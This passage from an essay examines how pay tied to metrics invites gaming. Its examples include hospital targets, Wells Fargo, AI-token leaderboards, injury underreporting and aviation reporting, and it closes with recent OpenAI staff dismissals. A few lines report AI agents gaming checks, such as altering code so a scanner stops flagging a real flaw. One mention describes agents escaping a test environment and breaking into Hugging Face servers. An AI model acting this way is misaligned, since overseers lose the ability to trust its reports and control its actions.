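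Some of the anger in the interviews was about a different bonus that managers received when doctors clicked through computerised reminders. Colleagues at one clinic had talked about refusing to click so that their bosses would lose money. An AI developer could provoke the same resentment by tying executives' pay to training that only their staff have to complete.

### Waiting times in England and Phoenix

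The strongest incentives in health care have been threats to managers' jobs. From 2001 the English government gave each hospital organisation between zero and three stars every year, mostly for meeting targets on waiting times. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that twelve organisations received no stars in the first year, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

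The share of patients spending more than four hours in English emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% by early 2004. Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of how some managers and staff met their targets. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within four hours of arrival. Others took the wheels off trolleys and called them beds. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target for life-threatening calls. The Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and an estimated 25 people lost some of their sight as a result.

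Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the reported improvement was real, because nobody had audited the figures systematically. Later studies suggest that much of it was. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) compared England with Scotland, which did not adopt the star ratings, and found that the English regime shortened long waits for planned treatment. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated that the four-hour target shortened affected patients' waits by 21 minutes and reduced their deaths by 14%. Doctors also admitted more of these patients to hospital, but the paper attributes the fall in deaths to the shorter waits.

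So a crude target, enforced by fear and openly gamed, probably saved more lives than Premier's carefully designed bonuses. Patients suffer from waiting, so meeting the target often helped them. The Bristol patients lost their sight because the target covered only one of the two queues they could be in.

The Phoenix scandal shows what can happen when staff can meet a target only on paper. The Department of Veterans Affairs wanted its hospitals to see new patients within 14 days, and the measure counted towards managers' performance awards. In 2014 a retired doctor, Sam Foote, alleged that the Phoenix hospital kept secret waiting lists and that patients had died on them. The department's inspector general found that 226 new patients had waited an average of 115 days for a first primary-care appointment, while the hospital had reported an average of 24. At least 1,700 veterans were waiting without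 appearing on the official list.

Waits were counted from the date the patient wanted to be seen, which the booking clerk entered. A clerk who entered the first available date instead reduced the recorded wait to zero. In a national audit that June, 13% of scheduling staff said someone had told them to enter a date other than the one the patient had asked for. The inspector general found that delays had harmed patients, some of whom died, but could not establish that the delays had caused their deaths. The secretary of veterans affairs, Eric Shinseki, resigned, and the department dropped the 14-day target, which its auditors called unattainable.

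A few years earlier, the same agency had paid doctors for blood-pressure care in a trial, without any comparable fraud. Outside reviewers picked the patients at random, the payments were small, and doctors could earn them by doing their ordinary job well. In Phoenix, the people under pressure recorded the number they were judged on, and the hospital didn't have enough doctors to meet the target honestly. An AI developer would recreate those conditions if it set a deadline for reviewing every safety report, hired too few reviewers to meet it, and let them record when each report arrived.

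### From hospitals to AI developers

Performance is far easier to measure at hospitals than at AI developers. A large hospital treats thousands of patients with pneumonia, so chance has little effect on its yearly figures. Decades of trials have established which treatments help. Deaths are hard to hide, and researchers could check them in national records that hospitals didn't control. AI developers have few serious incidents to count, there is little agreement about which safety practices work, and developers usually find and count their own failures. If paying for good indicators has seldom reduced deaths in hospitals, paying for worse ones is unlikely to do more for the safety of AI models.

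Payments might improve some work at an AI developer more than they improved hospital care. Many hospitals were already giving the recommended care to most patients, and the British payments achieved most where practices had been doing badly. Some work at an AI developer is probably being done badly too, especially in computer security, where good practice is well known but engineers put it off because something else is due. An AI developer that pays engineers to remove old access permissions might get a quick gain like the one British practices achieved with foot checks. The same evidence suggests that the gain would shrink within three years and reverse if the payments stopped.

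The hospital studies are least informative about individual engineers. Advancing Quality paid hospitals, Medicare's programmes pay hospitals, and the British scheme paid practices, so few of the doctors in these studies had a personal rating at stake, as Microsoft's employees do. Only the veterans' trial tested anything similar, with 77 doctors in its main analysis, and it measured a single task that takes a few minutes. The English star ratings are more informative about executives, who can lose their jobs over a metric and can tell other people to change it.

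## How staff inflate a number they are judged on

The booking clerks in Phoenix falsified waiting times when their hospital could not meet its target honestly. Staff at banks and technology companies have similarly inflated sales figures and counts of AI use, and staff at an AI developer could do the same with a safety count.

Suppose a director tells ten teams to run 100 safety tests each on a new model every month. One team has been running 60 carefully designed tests. Its engineers could spend weeks designing 40 more, or an afternoon rewording 40 old ones. Their manager reports the count every Friday to the director, who ranks the teams. The manager therefore asks the engineers about it daily, though she never tells anyone to reword a test. The director's dashboard counts the tests, and nobody reads them. By spring nine teams report 100, and the tenth, which still runs 60 good tests, is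 ranked last. Its engineers can copy the others or explain themselves at every review. The director is pleased with the results and raises the target to 120.

In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked, in writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once officials use it for control. The general form of his remark is called Goodhart's law, and *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) applies it to companies that reward staff for using AI. The American psychologist Donald Campbell went further, arguing that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it should be monitoring. This is now called Campbell's law, and it covers both the director's inability to tell which teams test well, which Goodhart's law also describes, and the afternoons those teams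 now spend rewording old tests.

### Wells Fargo's sales goals

The best-documented example comes from Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, which judged its branch staff on how many accounts, cards and other products they sold, often to existing customers. The case shows how pressure can distort a sales metric, but it isn't direct evidence about safety scores.

A law firm working for Wells Fargo's independent directors conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents for the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). The report found that executives raised the sales goals year after year and often expected only half the regions to meet them. Regions passed the goals down to branches and individual bankers. Daily and monthly reports called "Motivators" ranked managers against each other. In Los Angeles, district managers in costume formed a gauntlet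 that each manager ran through to report the number of sales at a whiteboard. Bonuses, promotions and, after 2010, performance ratings depended on sales results.

The bonuses for ordinary bankers were small. In early 2012 a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 a quarter, and one who averaged about eleven could earn $500. Two extra sales a day come to about 126 products over the 63 or so working days in a quarter, so the extra $250 worked out to about $2 per product, too little to tempt most people to forge a signature.

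Fear of losing their jobs seems to have mattered more to staff than bonuses. The law firm read 1,341 files on staff who had left after investigations of misconduct. Most of those dismissed had admitted it, and they often blamed the pressure to sell but seldom mentioned bonuses. They had an obvious motive to blame their bosses, but the firm thought that other evidence supported them. Only nine of the files included an accusation that a district manager had explicitly ordered misconduct, but managers could get false sales just by asking for sales figures several times a day.

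Bankers opened accounts that customers had not requested, forged signatures and created PINs for debit cards that nobody had ordered. Some opened accounts in relatives' names. One branch manager had a husband with 21 accounts and a teenage daughter with 24. The *Consent Order* (2016) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, reports that the bank's own analysis found 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit-card applications that customers may not have authorised, from just over four years. The bank had dismissed roughly 5,300 people for improper sales since the start of 2011. That is almost 400 suspect accounts and applications for each person dismissed, so either many of them were genuine or the bank missed most of the people involved.

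False sales also made the goals harder to reach, because the bank based each year's goal on the previous year's sales. Suppose a branch sells 1,000 products, of which customers wanted 900, and its goal rises by 10% a year while demand stays the same. It would need 200 false sales to reach 1,100 the next year and 310 to reach 1,210 the year after. An honest branch with the same goals would fall further behind every year.

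### How the bank's checks missed it

Wells Fargo was warned in August 2004, when a manager in its internal investigations group reported that cases of "gaming", the bank's own word, had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. The manager concluded that staff cheated because they feared for their jobs and recommended reducing or dropping the sales goals, noting that two rival banks had cut dismissals by changing their incentives. The law firm found no evidence that the recommendation went any higher. When the bank paid $3 billion to settle federal investigations in 2020, it admitted that top managers of the branch business had known about the gaming since 2002, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*.

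The bank relied mainly on training, detection and dismissals. It introduced a training programme on honest selling in 2002 and more ethics courses after an internal review about ten years later, but bankers who took the ethics courses could still get calls about their daily numbers. The reviewers also recommended that the bank stop raising its goals. The bank lowered them slightly for 2013, but staff still could not reach them.

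Staff also gamed the quality measures that managers added. To discourage empty accounts, the bank tracked the share of new accounts in which the customer deposited money. Bankers responded by briefly moving a customer's money into the new account, which the bank called "simulated funding". Because the bank also surveyed customers, some staff replaced the phone numbers of people who might complain. One branch manager's falsifications led to the deletion of at least 192 numbers. In Arizona, where managers had to keep at least 87.5% of new accounts funded, the regional head reminded a district manager of the "opportunity costs" of reaching 100%.

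In 2015 Wells Fargo's chief executive, John Stumpf, wrote that about two-thirds of the people dismissed for gaming had tampered with the monitoring, for example by changing phone numbers. He meant this as reassurance that staff were not forcing products on customers. If he was right about the proportion, it should have alarmed him, because staff were disabling the checks he relied on.

Stumpf learned in late 2013 that the bank was dismissing about 1,000 people a year, or 1% of the branch business's staff, and concluded that the other 99% were doing their jobs properly. But the 1% included only people the bank had caught. If its checks caught one in ten cheats each year, 10% of the staff would have been cheating.

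The bank's internal auditors rated its controls on sales misconduct "Effective" in 2011 and again in December 2013, two months after the *Los Angeles Times* first wrote about the problem. They were satisfied because the bank investigated allegations and fired employees it found guilty. In 2012 they concluded, mainly from reading the bonus plans, that the plans balanced sales with service and quality. They interviewed no bankers. They found culture "squishy" and hard to test, but rated the branch business's culture "Strong" in 2013 and 2014 and "Satisfactory" for 2015. An auditor who examined an AI developer's safety bonuses in this way would approve them after reading the policy and confirming that someone investigates incidents.

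The bank-wide total wouldn't have helped them either, because the falsified sales barely changed it. Executives boasted about the number of products per customer household, which the bank reported as 6.16 at the end of 2013. The directors' consultants found that removing every suspect or unfunded account never lowered that figure by more than 0.04 in any quarter, even though thousands of people had falsified sales to meet their own targets. A company-wide safety score could hide a great deal of gaming for the same reason.

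Managers who objected got little help. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, argued against the goals and discussed them with the bank's chief risk officer. Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the branch business, told her to stop talking to him. A branch manager in Pomona, California, reported that bankers under her were opening accounts without customers' knowledge, and the bank dismissed her in September 2011. The government ordered the bank to reinstate her and pay $577,500, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *OSHA orders Wells Fargo to reinstate SoCal whistleblower*. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that many employees said the bank had fired or disciplined them after they called its ethics hotline. The directors' law firm found no pattern of retaliation, but its review was unfinished, and only three of the 11 former employees it wanted to interview agreed to talk.

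Wells Fargo dropped its product sales goals in October 2016. It raised the share of fixed pay, based bonuses on customer service and planned at least 15,000 site visits a year. It also hired mystery shoppers and began emailing customers automatically when someone opened an account in their name. The email is probably the best of these checks, because the customer gains nothing when the banker's numbers go up. Customer service bonuses are easier to game, because staff had already learned to keep unhappy customers out of surveys.

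The *Consent Order* (2016) from a second regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), required the bank to assess the risks of any new incentive plan for sales staff in writing before introducing it. An AI developer could do the same before tying pay to a safety metric, starting with how staff would fake it.

### AI-use scores at Meta, Amazon and Duolingo

In 2026, staff at several technology companies inflated their recorded AI use. Their employers counted the tokens each person used, hoping that people who used more were getting more done. A token is a piece of text that a model processes, about four characters long.

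Meta told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation for 2026, and in January of that year it revised its reviews to pay top performers bonuses of up to 200%. The heise article *Meta ties employee performance to AI usage* describes a review tool called Checkpoint that can count the lines of code an engineer wrote with AI, along with about 200 other data points, such as errors in the code.

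One Meta employee then used company data to build a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that it covered more than 85,000 employees and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Some employees left AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, running for hours to raise their totals. The leaderboard closed two days after the press reported on it, and Meta said its creator had taken it down without being asked.

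Gergely spoke to people at several of these companies for *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. Meta engineers told him that those at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work. One said that some outages seemed to come from careless AI-written code, as if the developer had cared more about volume than quality. This is one person's impression, but Campbell's law predicts this sort of damage.

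At Microsoft, an engineer admitted asking AI questions that the documentation already answered and prototyping features only to throw them away. The engineer was new, worried about job security, and did not want to be seen as someone who "uses too little AI". At Salesforce, people looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. If everyone aims 10% above last month's average, the average nearly doubles in seven months, even if no one does more useful work.

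Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to The Decoder's *“Tokenmaxxing” spreads at Amazon*. The company had told staff that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but some ran agents on needless tasks anyway. "Managers are looking at it," one employee said. An employee told 404 Media about cheating after management complained that they weren't using AI enough.

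All these accounts come from a few mostly anonymous employees, and nobody has measured how common the practice was. Some heavy users were surely doing good work. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent as much as his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. Token counts may well have been a fair sign of productivity before anyone ranked employees by them.

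Staff may game a number even when it has no formal effect on pay, as happened at Amazon. Employees there judged the leaderboard's importance by whether managers looked at it and ignored the official policy. An AI developer that shows each engineer's safety figures on a dashboard "for information only" should expect some of the same behaviour.

Agents also made it very easy to inflate the number. Wells Fargo's bankers had to invent accounts one at a time and risked prosecution. Meta's heaviest user averaged 281 billion tokens over the 30 days, roughly a trillion characters, and an agent can produce that kind of volume while its owner sleeps. Staff could use agents to inflate any safety metric that counts something an agent can produce.

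The companies withdrew these measures quickly. In late May 2026 Amazon closed KiroRank, a leaderboard that a group of employees had built. Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026) quotes Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, telling staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." The official explanation was that the leaderboard had achieved its goal, but several employees told 404 Media they suspected the reasons were cheating and cost.

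Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, announced in April 2025 that it would consider AI use in performance reviews. Munis (2026) reports in *‘I’m not going to force you’* that chief executive Luis von Ahn dropped the idea within a year, after employees asked whether the company wanted them to use AI for its own sake. He concluded that what mattered was doing the job as well as possible, with AI where it helped. He did not mention cheating. Staff complained openly and he changed his mind, which is how a company with a healthy culture would deal with a bad metric.

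Wells Fargo took 14 years to do what Amazon did in months. One likely reason is that wasted tokens appear on the company's own bill. Gergely estimates that Meta's month of use could have cost more than $100 million even at a discount. But false accounts looked like good news to everyone who saw the figures. Inflated safety counts would also look like good news and cost the company little until something went wrong, so executives would have little reason to examine them.

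### How an engineer could inflate a safety count

No AI developer is publicly known to have caught staff inflating safety counts with agents, but the method is easy to work out. Suppose a team earns a bonus for closing 90% of its security flaws within 30 days. It has closed 24 of the 40 on its list, or 60%, and the other 16 are hard to fix. An engineer tells an agent to search the code for anything that could count as a flaw. The agent finds 120 trivial ones, such as unused permissions on a test server, and fixes them overnight. The team has now closed 144 of 160 flaws, or 90%, and earns its bonus with all 16 hard flaws still open.

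An engineer may inflate the number without intending to cheat. If she asks an agent to clear the list of reported flaws by Friday, it may change the code so that the scanner stops reporting a flaw that is still there, and she might be too busy to notice. Google's researchers found this kind of shortcut in their training run.

Staff can also easily inflate a count of safety tests, since an AI agent can turn one test into 500 by rewording the question. This is hard to police because some rewordings do get past a model's refusals, so the reviewer has to judge whether the 500 tests could have revealed anything that the first one didn't.

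Someone outside the team can spot the padding in the list of flaws by reading a few entries. Of the 144 closed flaws, 120 are trivial, so five picked at random would almost certainly include several. The reviewer has to check whether each flaw mattered, because an auditor who checked only whether the team had really closed it would approve all 120 trivial ones. Wells Fargo's auditors did something close to this.

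False entries are harder to find when they are few among many real ones. If 50 of 1,000 closures are false, a reviewer who checks ten at random has a 40% chance of finding at least one, and needs to check about 60 for a 95% chance. It makes sense to check every closure of a serious flaw, sample the rest, and let someone other than the engineer decide which flaws are serious. A reviewer could also use an agent to try to reproduce every flaw marked as closed.

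The company could also stop engineers from adding flaws to their own scored list. That would end the padding, but engineers would no longer get credit for finding a danger that nobody had listed, work that scores already tend to neglect. Letting engineers add flaws and having someone else grade them would keep that credit but take up the grader's time.

A planted fault is the safety-testing equivalent of a mystery shopper. One group trains a copy of the model to misbehave in a particular way, and the testing team has to find out what is wrong with it. The team would miss the fault if it asked the wrong question in five hundred different wordings. The exercise is too slow to repeat every week, and a team that knows which copy has the fault will look harder than usual.

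Shopify, an online shopping company, had a simpler way to check its own AI-use leaderboard. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the people who spent the most what they were building. When someone's spending spiked in a day, the company cut off their access until they confirmed it was deliberate. It also renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Gergely thinks this worked because anyone inflating their usage would have had an embarrassing conversation. Most of this evidence comes from Thawar himself, but a head of security could easily do the same by reading the work of whichever team closes the most flaws.

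### Whether a better metric is enough

Supporters of scoring can reply that these companies chose bad metrics, which is no argument against measuring. Token counts measure what an employee consumes, which is a poor guide to how well they work. Omnisend, a marketing software company, rewards staff who use AI well, judging them by the time and money they save and how many colleagues adopt their methods. In England, the four-hour target probably saved lives even though hospital managers gamed it.

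Wells Fargo is the harder case for this reply because the bank did try to measure better things. Tolstedt wrote in 2004 that paying bankers on sales per day alone was "asking for trouble" and that a bank needed a balance of measures. By the end of 2013, her business also scored funding rates, signature rates and customer experience. Staff faked several of these too, because the sales goals were out of reach and their jobs still seemed to depend on meeting them.

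Reducing the pressure seems to have helped more. The bank began lowering its goals in 2013. Allegations of sales misconduct fell from 1,469 in the last quarter of that year to 958 in the first quarter of 2016, and departures over misconduct fell from 447 to 162. The share of accounts that were funded, which had dropped from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, rose above 95% by 2016. Lower goals can't explain all of the improvement, because the bank was also watching staff more closely over the same period, although it paused some of its monitoring for a few months.

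Measurement can still be useful even when staff fake the figures. In 2013 the bank's monitoring staff noticed unusual patterns of funding and changes of phone number in their reports, which led to the Los Angeles investigation. Bankers had faked these figures to get credit for sales, but the monitoring staff weren't trying to meet a sales goal. An AI developer could similarly learn a lot from counting closed flaws, as long as the people studying the count don't gain from a high one.

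Amazon has moved from token counts to "normalised deployments" to encourage staff to use AI for productive code, according to LatestLY's *Amazon AI Leaderboard Shut Down*. Releasing code is closer to useful work than using tokens. But an engineer with an agent can split one change into five releases, so the new number will stay reliable only if Amazon adjusts for that and managers don't start ranking people by it.

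## How people stop reporting problems that count against them

An engineer can lower a count of incidents just by keeping quiet, whereas raising a count of closed flaws requires her to produce something, even if it is only trivial entries. Suppose a company counts incidents against the engineer who caused them, and one engineer's mistake leaves a model's weights exposed for a month. She can fix the problem in an afternoon, and if nobody else noticed it and she doesn't report it, it won't appear on her record.

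Managers use incident counts to judge how safe the company is, and engineers use the underlying reports to learn what went wrong before something worse happens. If bonuses depend on a low count, staff have a reason to withhold reports. When they do, the count becomes unreliable and engineers miss early warnings.

The number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that staff report, and a manager sees only the number of reports.

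| Year | Incidents | Share that staff report | Reports the manager sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| After it, if staff work more safely | 60 | 80% | 48 |
| After it, if staff keep quiet | 120 | 40% | 48 |

Either way, the manager sees a 40% improvement and pays the bonus. But if staff are reporting less, 72 incidents go unreported, up from 20, so nobody fixes their causes and similar incidents follow. BP executives relied on this kind of number when they did not intervene at the Texas City refinery because injuries were down.

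The engineer's choice comes down to three quantities. Let R be what she loses by reporting, D what she loses if the company discovers that she hid the mistake, and q the chance that it does. Considering only money, she reports if

R < q × D

If reporting a mistake would cost an employee a $20,000 bonus and discovery would cost her $200,000 in pay and shares, she will keep quiet whenever she thinks the chance of discovery is below 10%. The company could punish concealment more harshly, but that can backfire. Someone who hesitated for a week has already concealed the mistake, and a harsher punishment gives her more reason to go on hiding it. Better logs would make discovery more likely. Ensuring that a report can't affect her bonus works even when discovery is very unlikely.

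A team bonus adds pressure from colleagues not to report. If each of eight people gets $5,000 for a year with no reported incidents, one honest report costs the other seven a total of $35,000.

### How many injuries go unreported

Workplace injuries are the best-studied case. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 American studies and found that between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported an injury or illness to their managers or to workers' compensation, the insurance for people hurt at work. The range is wide partly because researchers asked different questions. The lowest figure comes from carpenters asked about their whole careers, and the highest from nursing-home staff who had recently had back pain and hadn't made an insurance claim. Most of the studies also surveyed whoever was easy to reach.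 Together they show that not reporting injuries is common, but they can't give a reliable rate.

Fear came up in all 12 studies that examined why workers didn't report injuries. Some were afraid of losing their job or a promotion, and others of being seen as careless or as a complainer. Workers also said that reporting took too long, or that the injury was minor or just part of the job. Dropping a no-injury bonus would remove only one of these reasons.

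Highly trained people also leave injuries unreported. In a study of 699 surgeons in training, about half had not reported a needlestick injury, even though these injuries can transmit HIV or hepatitis. They were more likely to report if the patient was known to be high-risk, and less likely if they had never heard about a colleague's experience of reporting. AI engineers may be more like these surgeons than like the hotel cleaners the review also covers. An engineer who has never seen a colleague report a mistake without losing standing has little reason to expect that she could do so herself.

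Evidence that bonuses stop people reporting problems is weaker than critics of safety bonuses often suggest. Hester Lipscomb and colleagues surveyed 1,020 apprentice carpenters in union training programmes for a study published in 2013. More than half worked at a site that rewarded workers for avoiding injuries or penalised them for getting hurt. Reporting was about half as common at sites that disciplined injured workers, but the survey found little sign that rewards reduced it. Kyung and colleagues list no-injury rewards among the factors associated with more reporting, though they rate that evidence as low in certainty. Perhaps the firms that give rewards also keep better records. The carpenters' survey is therefore good evidence against punishing people for getting hurt, but it does little to support the case against bonuses.

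In a smaller survey of 135 union construction workers, some did say, as critics expect, that they would rather keep their reward for having no lost-time injury than file a claim. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in 2012 that there was little research on whether such rewards discourage reporting. It estimated that 22% of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates. It based its warning that these schemes might discourage reporting mostly on the views of safety experts and industry officials.

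A study of Finnish farmers provides better evidence because it followed claims over time instead of asking people what they remembered. In 1997 the farmers' accident insurer began giving a discount to farmers who made no claims. Claims for minor injuries fell, but claims for serious ones did not. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) includes this study in a review of 100 evaluations.

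If farmers had made their farms safer by repairing ladders and putting guards on machines, they should have had fewer broken legs as well as fewer bruises. A farmer with a bruised hand can skip a €60 claim to protect a €100 discount, but one who can't work for two months needs the money. A drop only in small claims is therefore consistent with farmers hiding minor injuries. But farmers may instead have become careful in ways that prevent only small accidents, and serious injuries are rarer, so a real decline in them is harder to detect. The farmers were self-employed and had no manager to fear, so the discount alone was probably enough to keep small claims out of the insurer's figures.

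An AI developer could look for the same pattern after it introduces a bonus, though it might have only one or two serious incidents a year to compare.

### What American regulators allow

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, tried to restrict these bonuses in 2016. A new rule barred employers from punishing workers for reporting an injury, and OSHA explained that denying someone a bonus for reporting one would count as punishment. A prize draw open only to workers without injuries was therefore legally risky.

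In October 2018, OSHA softened its position in a memo. Employers could give prizes for injury-free months, or judge managers by their unit's injury record, as long as this didn't discourage reporting. OSHA warned that telling staff they were free to report might not be enough if reporting meant losing a substantial reward. It suggested precautions such as rewarding people who point out hazards and measuring whether staff are willing to report.

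The memo is still a useful checklist for an AI developer, although the rule covers injuries to workers and does not apply to a leaked model. It leaves the hardest step, measuring willingness to report, to the employer. To do this, a company needs to know about incidents that nobody reported, usually by comparing the reports with automatic logs or an anonymous survey.

### Reporting without penalty in aviation

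In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake near the same mountain and narrowly missed it. They reported the mistake to United, which warned its own pilots, but there was no regular way for the warning to reach TWA.

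The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then set up a national reporting system. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so it asked the space agency NASA, which can do neither, to run the system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may phone to ask for details, and then they remove the name and return the part of the form that identifies the sender. If the problem could endanger others, they send an alert.

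The FAA offers these people limited protection. It waives the fine or suspension for someone who broke a rule unintentionally and sent NASA a report within ten days, provided that the person has no recent record of violations. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. R is therefore negative for a pilot who has strayed from the assigned altitude, as the report protects her licence if the FAA finds out another way.

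NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports. NASA warns users that the number of reports can't show how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary. So it uses the reports to find dangers and doesn't treat their number as a score. Nobody can say how much of the later improvement in air safety is due to the system, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same decades.

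The distinction behind these rules is called "just culture". The EU's 2014 law on reporting in aviation protects people from punishment for decisions that fit their experience and training, but not for "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts". Safety specialists often apply a substitution test, asking whether another competent person in the same position might have done the same thing. If so, punishing the person involved won't prevent it from happening again.

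Suppose one engineer exposes a model's weights because she misreads a confusing settings page, and another knowingly breaks the rules by turning off access logs that slow her work. Nobody exploits the missing logs, so an incident count would penalise only the first engineer. Under just culture, the company would thank the first engineer for reporting her mistake, fix the settings page and discipline the second.

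Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, argues that who decides whether an act was reckless matters more than where they draw the line. If the engineer's manager would lose a bonus over the incident, he has a motive to call her reckless instead of blaming the settings page.

### When more reports are good news

A company that makes reporting safer should expect the number of reported problems to rise at first. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, studied medication errors on hospital units and found more of them on the better-led units, the opposite of what she expected. An interviewer who didn't know the error figures found that staff on those units talked more openly about mistakes, so they were probably reporting errors that other units hid. The study covered only eight units, but it shows how a manager who rewards low error counts could end up rewarding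 the worst-led team.

A rise in reports can also mean that more problems are occurring. After the FAA let air traffic controllers report their own errors without punishment, recorded cases of them letting aircraft get too close together rose by 53% in a year. FAA officials attributed the rise to better reporting. But the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found a 39% rise at centres where software had already been detecting such errors automatically, so much of the overall increase was probably real. An AI developer could make the same comparison for anything it can log automatically, such as unauthorised copying of files, but hardly for an engineer's private doubt about a test result.

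A small reward for reporting problems at least encourages people to report them, and OSHA's memo treats rewards for reporting hazards as always acceptable. But paying for each report also brings in reports that nobody needs. Suppose reviewers at an AI developer can examine 100 reports a week, and staff send 60, five of them serious. The company starts paying $100 for each report, and 600 arrive, eight of them serious. Reviewers who pick reports at random will now find, on average, between one and two of the serious ones a week instead of all five.

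A similar problem affected curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its developers paid outsiders who found security flaws in it, but stopped in January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that the share of genuine reports had fallen from more than 15% to below 5%, and he blamed much of the drop on AI-written submissions. Employees have more to lose than strangers do by submitting bad reports, because their colleagues have to read them, but they also have AI agents that can write hundreds of plausible reports overnight.

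### OpenAI's policy and the dismissals of October 2026

The main public evidence on speaking up inside an AI developer concerns OpenAI and does not involve safety scores. In January, OpenAI (2026) published its Raising Concerns Policy, which it says protects employees' right to raise issues about AI safety, the law or company rules. The company prohibits retaliation and recognises employees' right to go to government agencies. Since April 2024 it has also run a telephone line that staff can use anonymously. Employees must still keep trade secrets confidential, except where the law protects the disclosure.

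In the aviation system, pilots report to an agency that has no power over them, while OpenAI's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. Some issues may also go to the board's audit committee. Anonymity helps, but if only five people worked on a test, a complaint about it points to one of them. A ban on retaliation also protects people who complain about others more clearly than people who admit their own mistakes.

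At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's side of the investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

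OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. OpenAI has not published the details.

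The three gave a different account in a letter on 8 October and in their own posts. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, quotes him as saying OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and openly sides with the three.

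Wang's case is the closest to the engineer with the exposed weights. She said OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Koch writes that she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes. If that is the whole story, she lost her job over an honest error that she reported at once, which is what just culture is meant to prevent. But OpenAI alleges several violations, and outsiders can't check either version.

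The letter warned that the dismissals were making remaining staff afraid to speak. Its writers have an obvious interest in saying so, but others share the worry. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers. The fear of speaking up also extends beyond one company. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, describes a study in which AI workers kept their safety concerns to themselves because they feared for their reputations.

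### David Robinson's resignation

Two days after news of the dismissals broke, David Robinson published an essay in *The Atlantic* explaining why he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and he thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little time for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson described his former colleagues as hard-working people who try to make good choices, so his complaint was about the conditions they work in.

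Robinson objected most to OpenAI's reliance on trial and error. The company releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026).

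A company that learns by trial and error, as Robinson describes, depends on hearing about its errors. Fear of reporting would therefore do more damage there than at a plant with several independent safeguards, which can better survive a mistake that someone hid. Robinson's essay isn't about retaliation, and TechCrunch reported no connection between his departure and the dismissals.

### How staff might read a safety score

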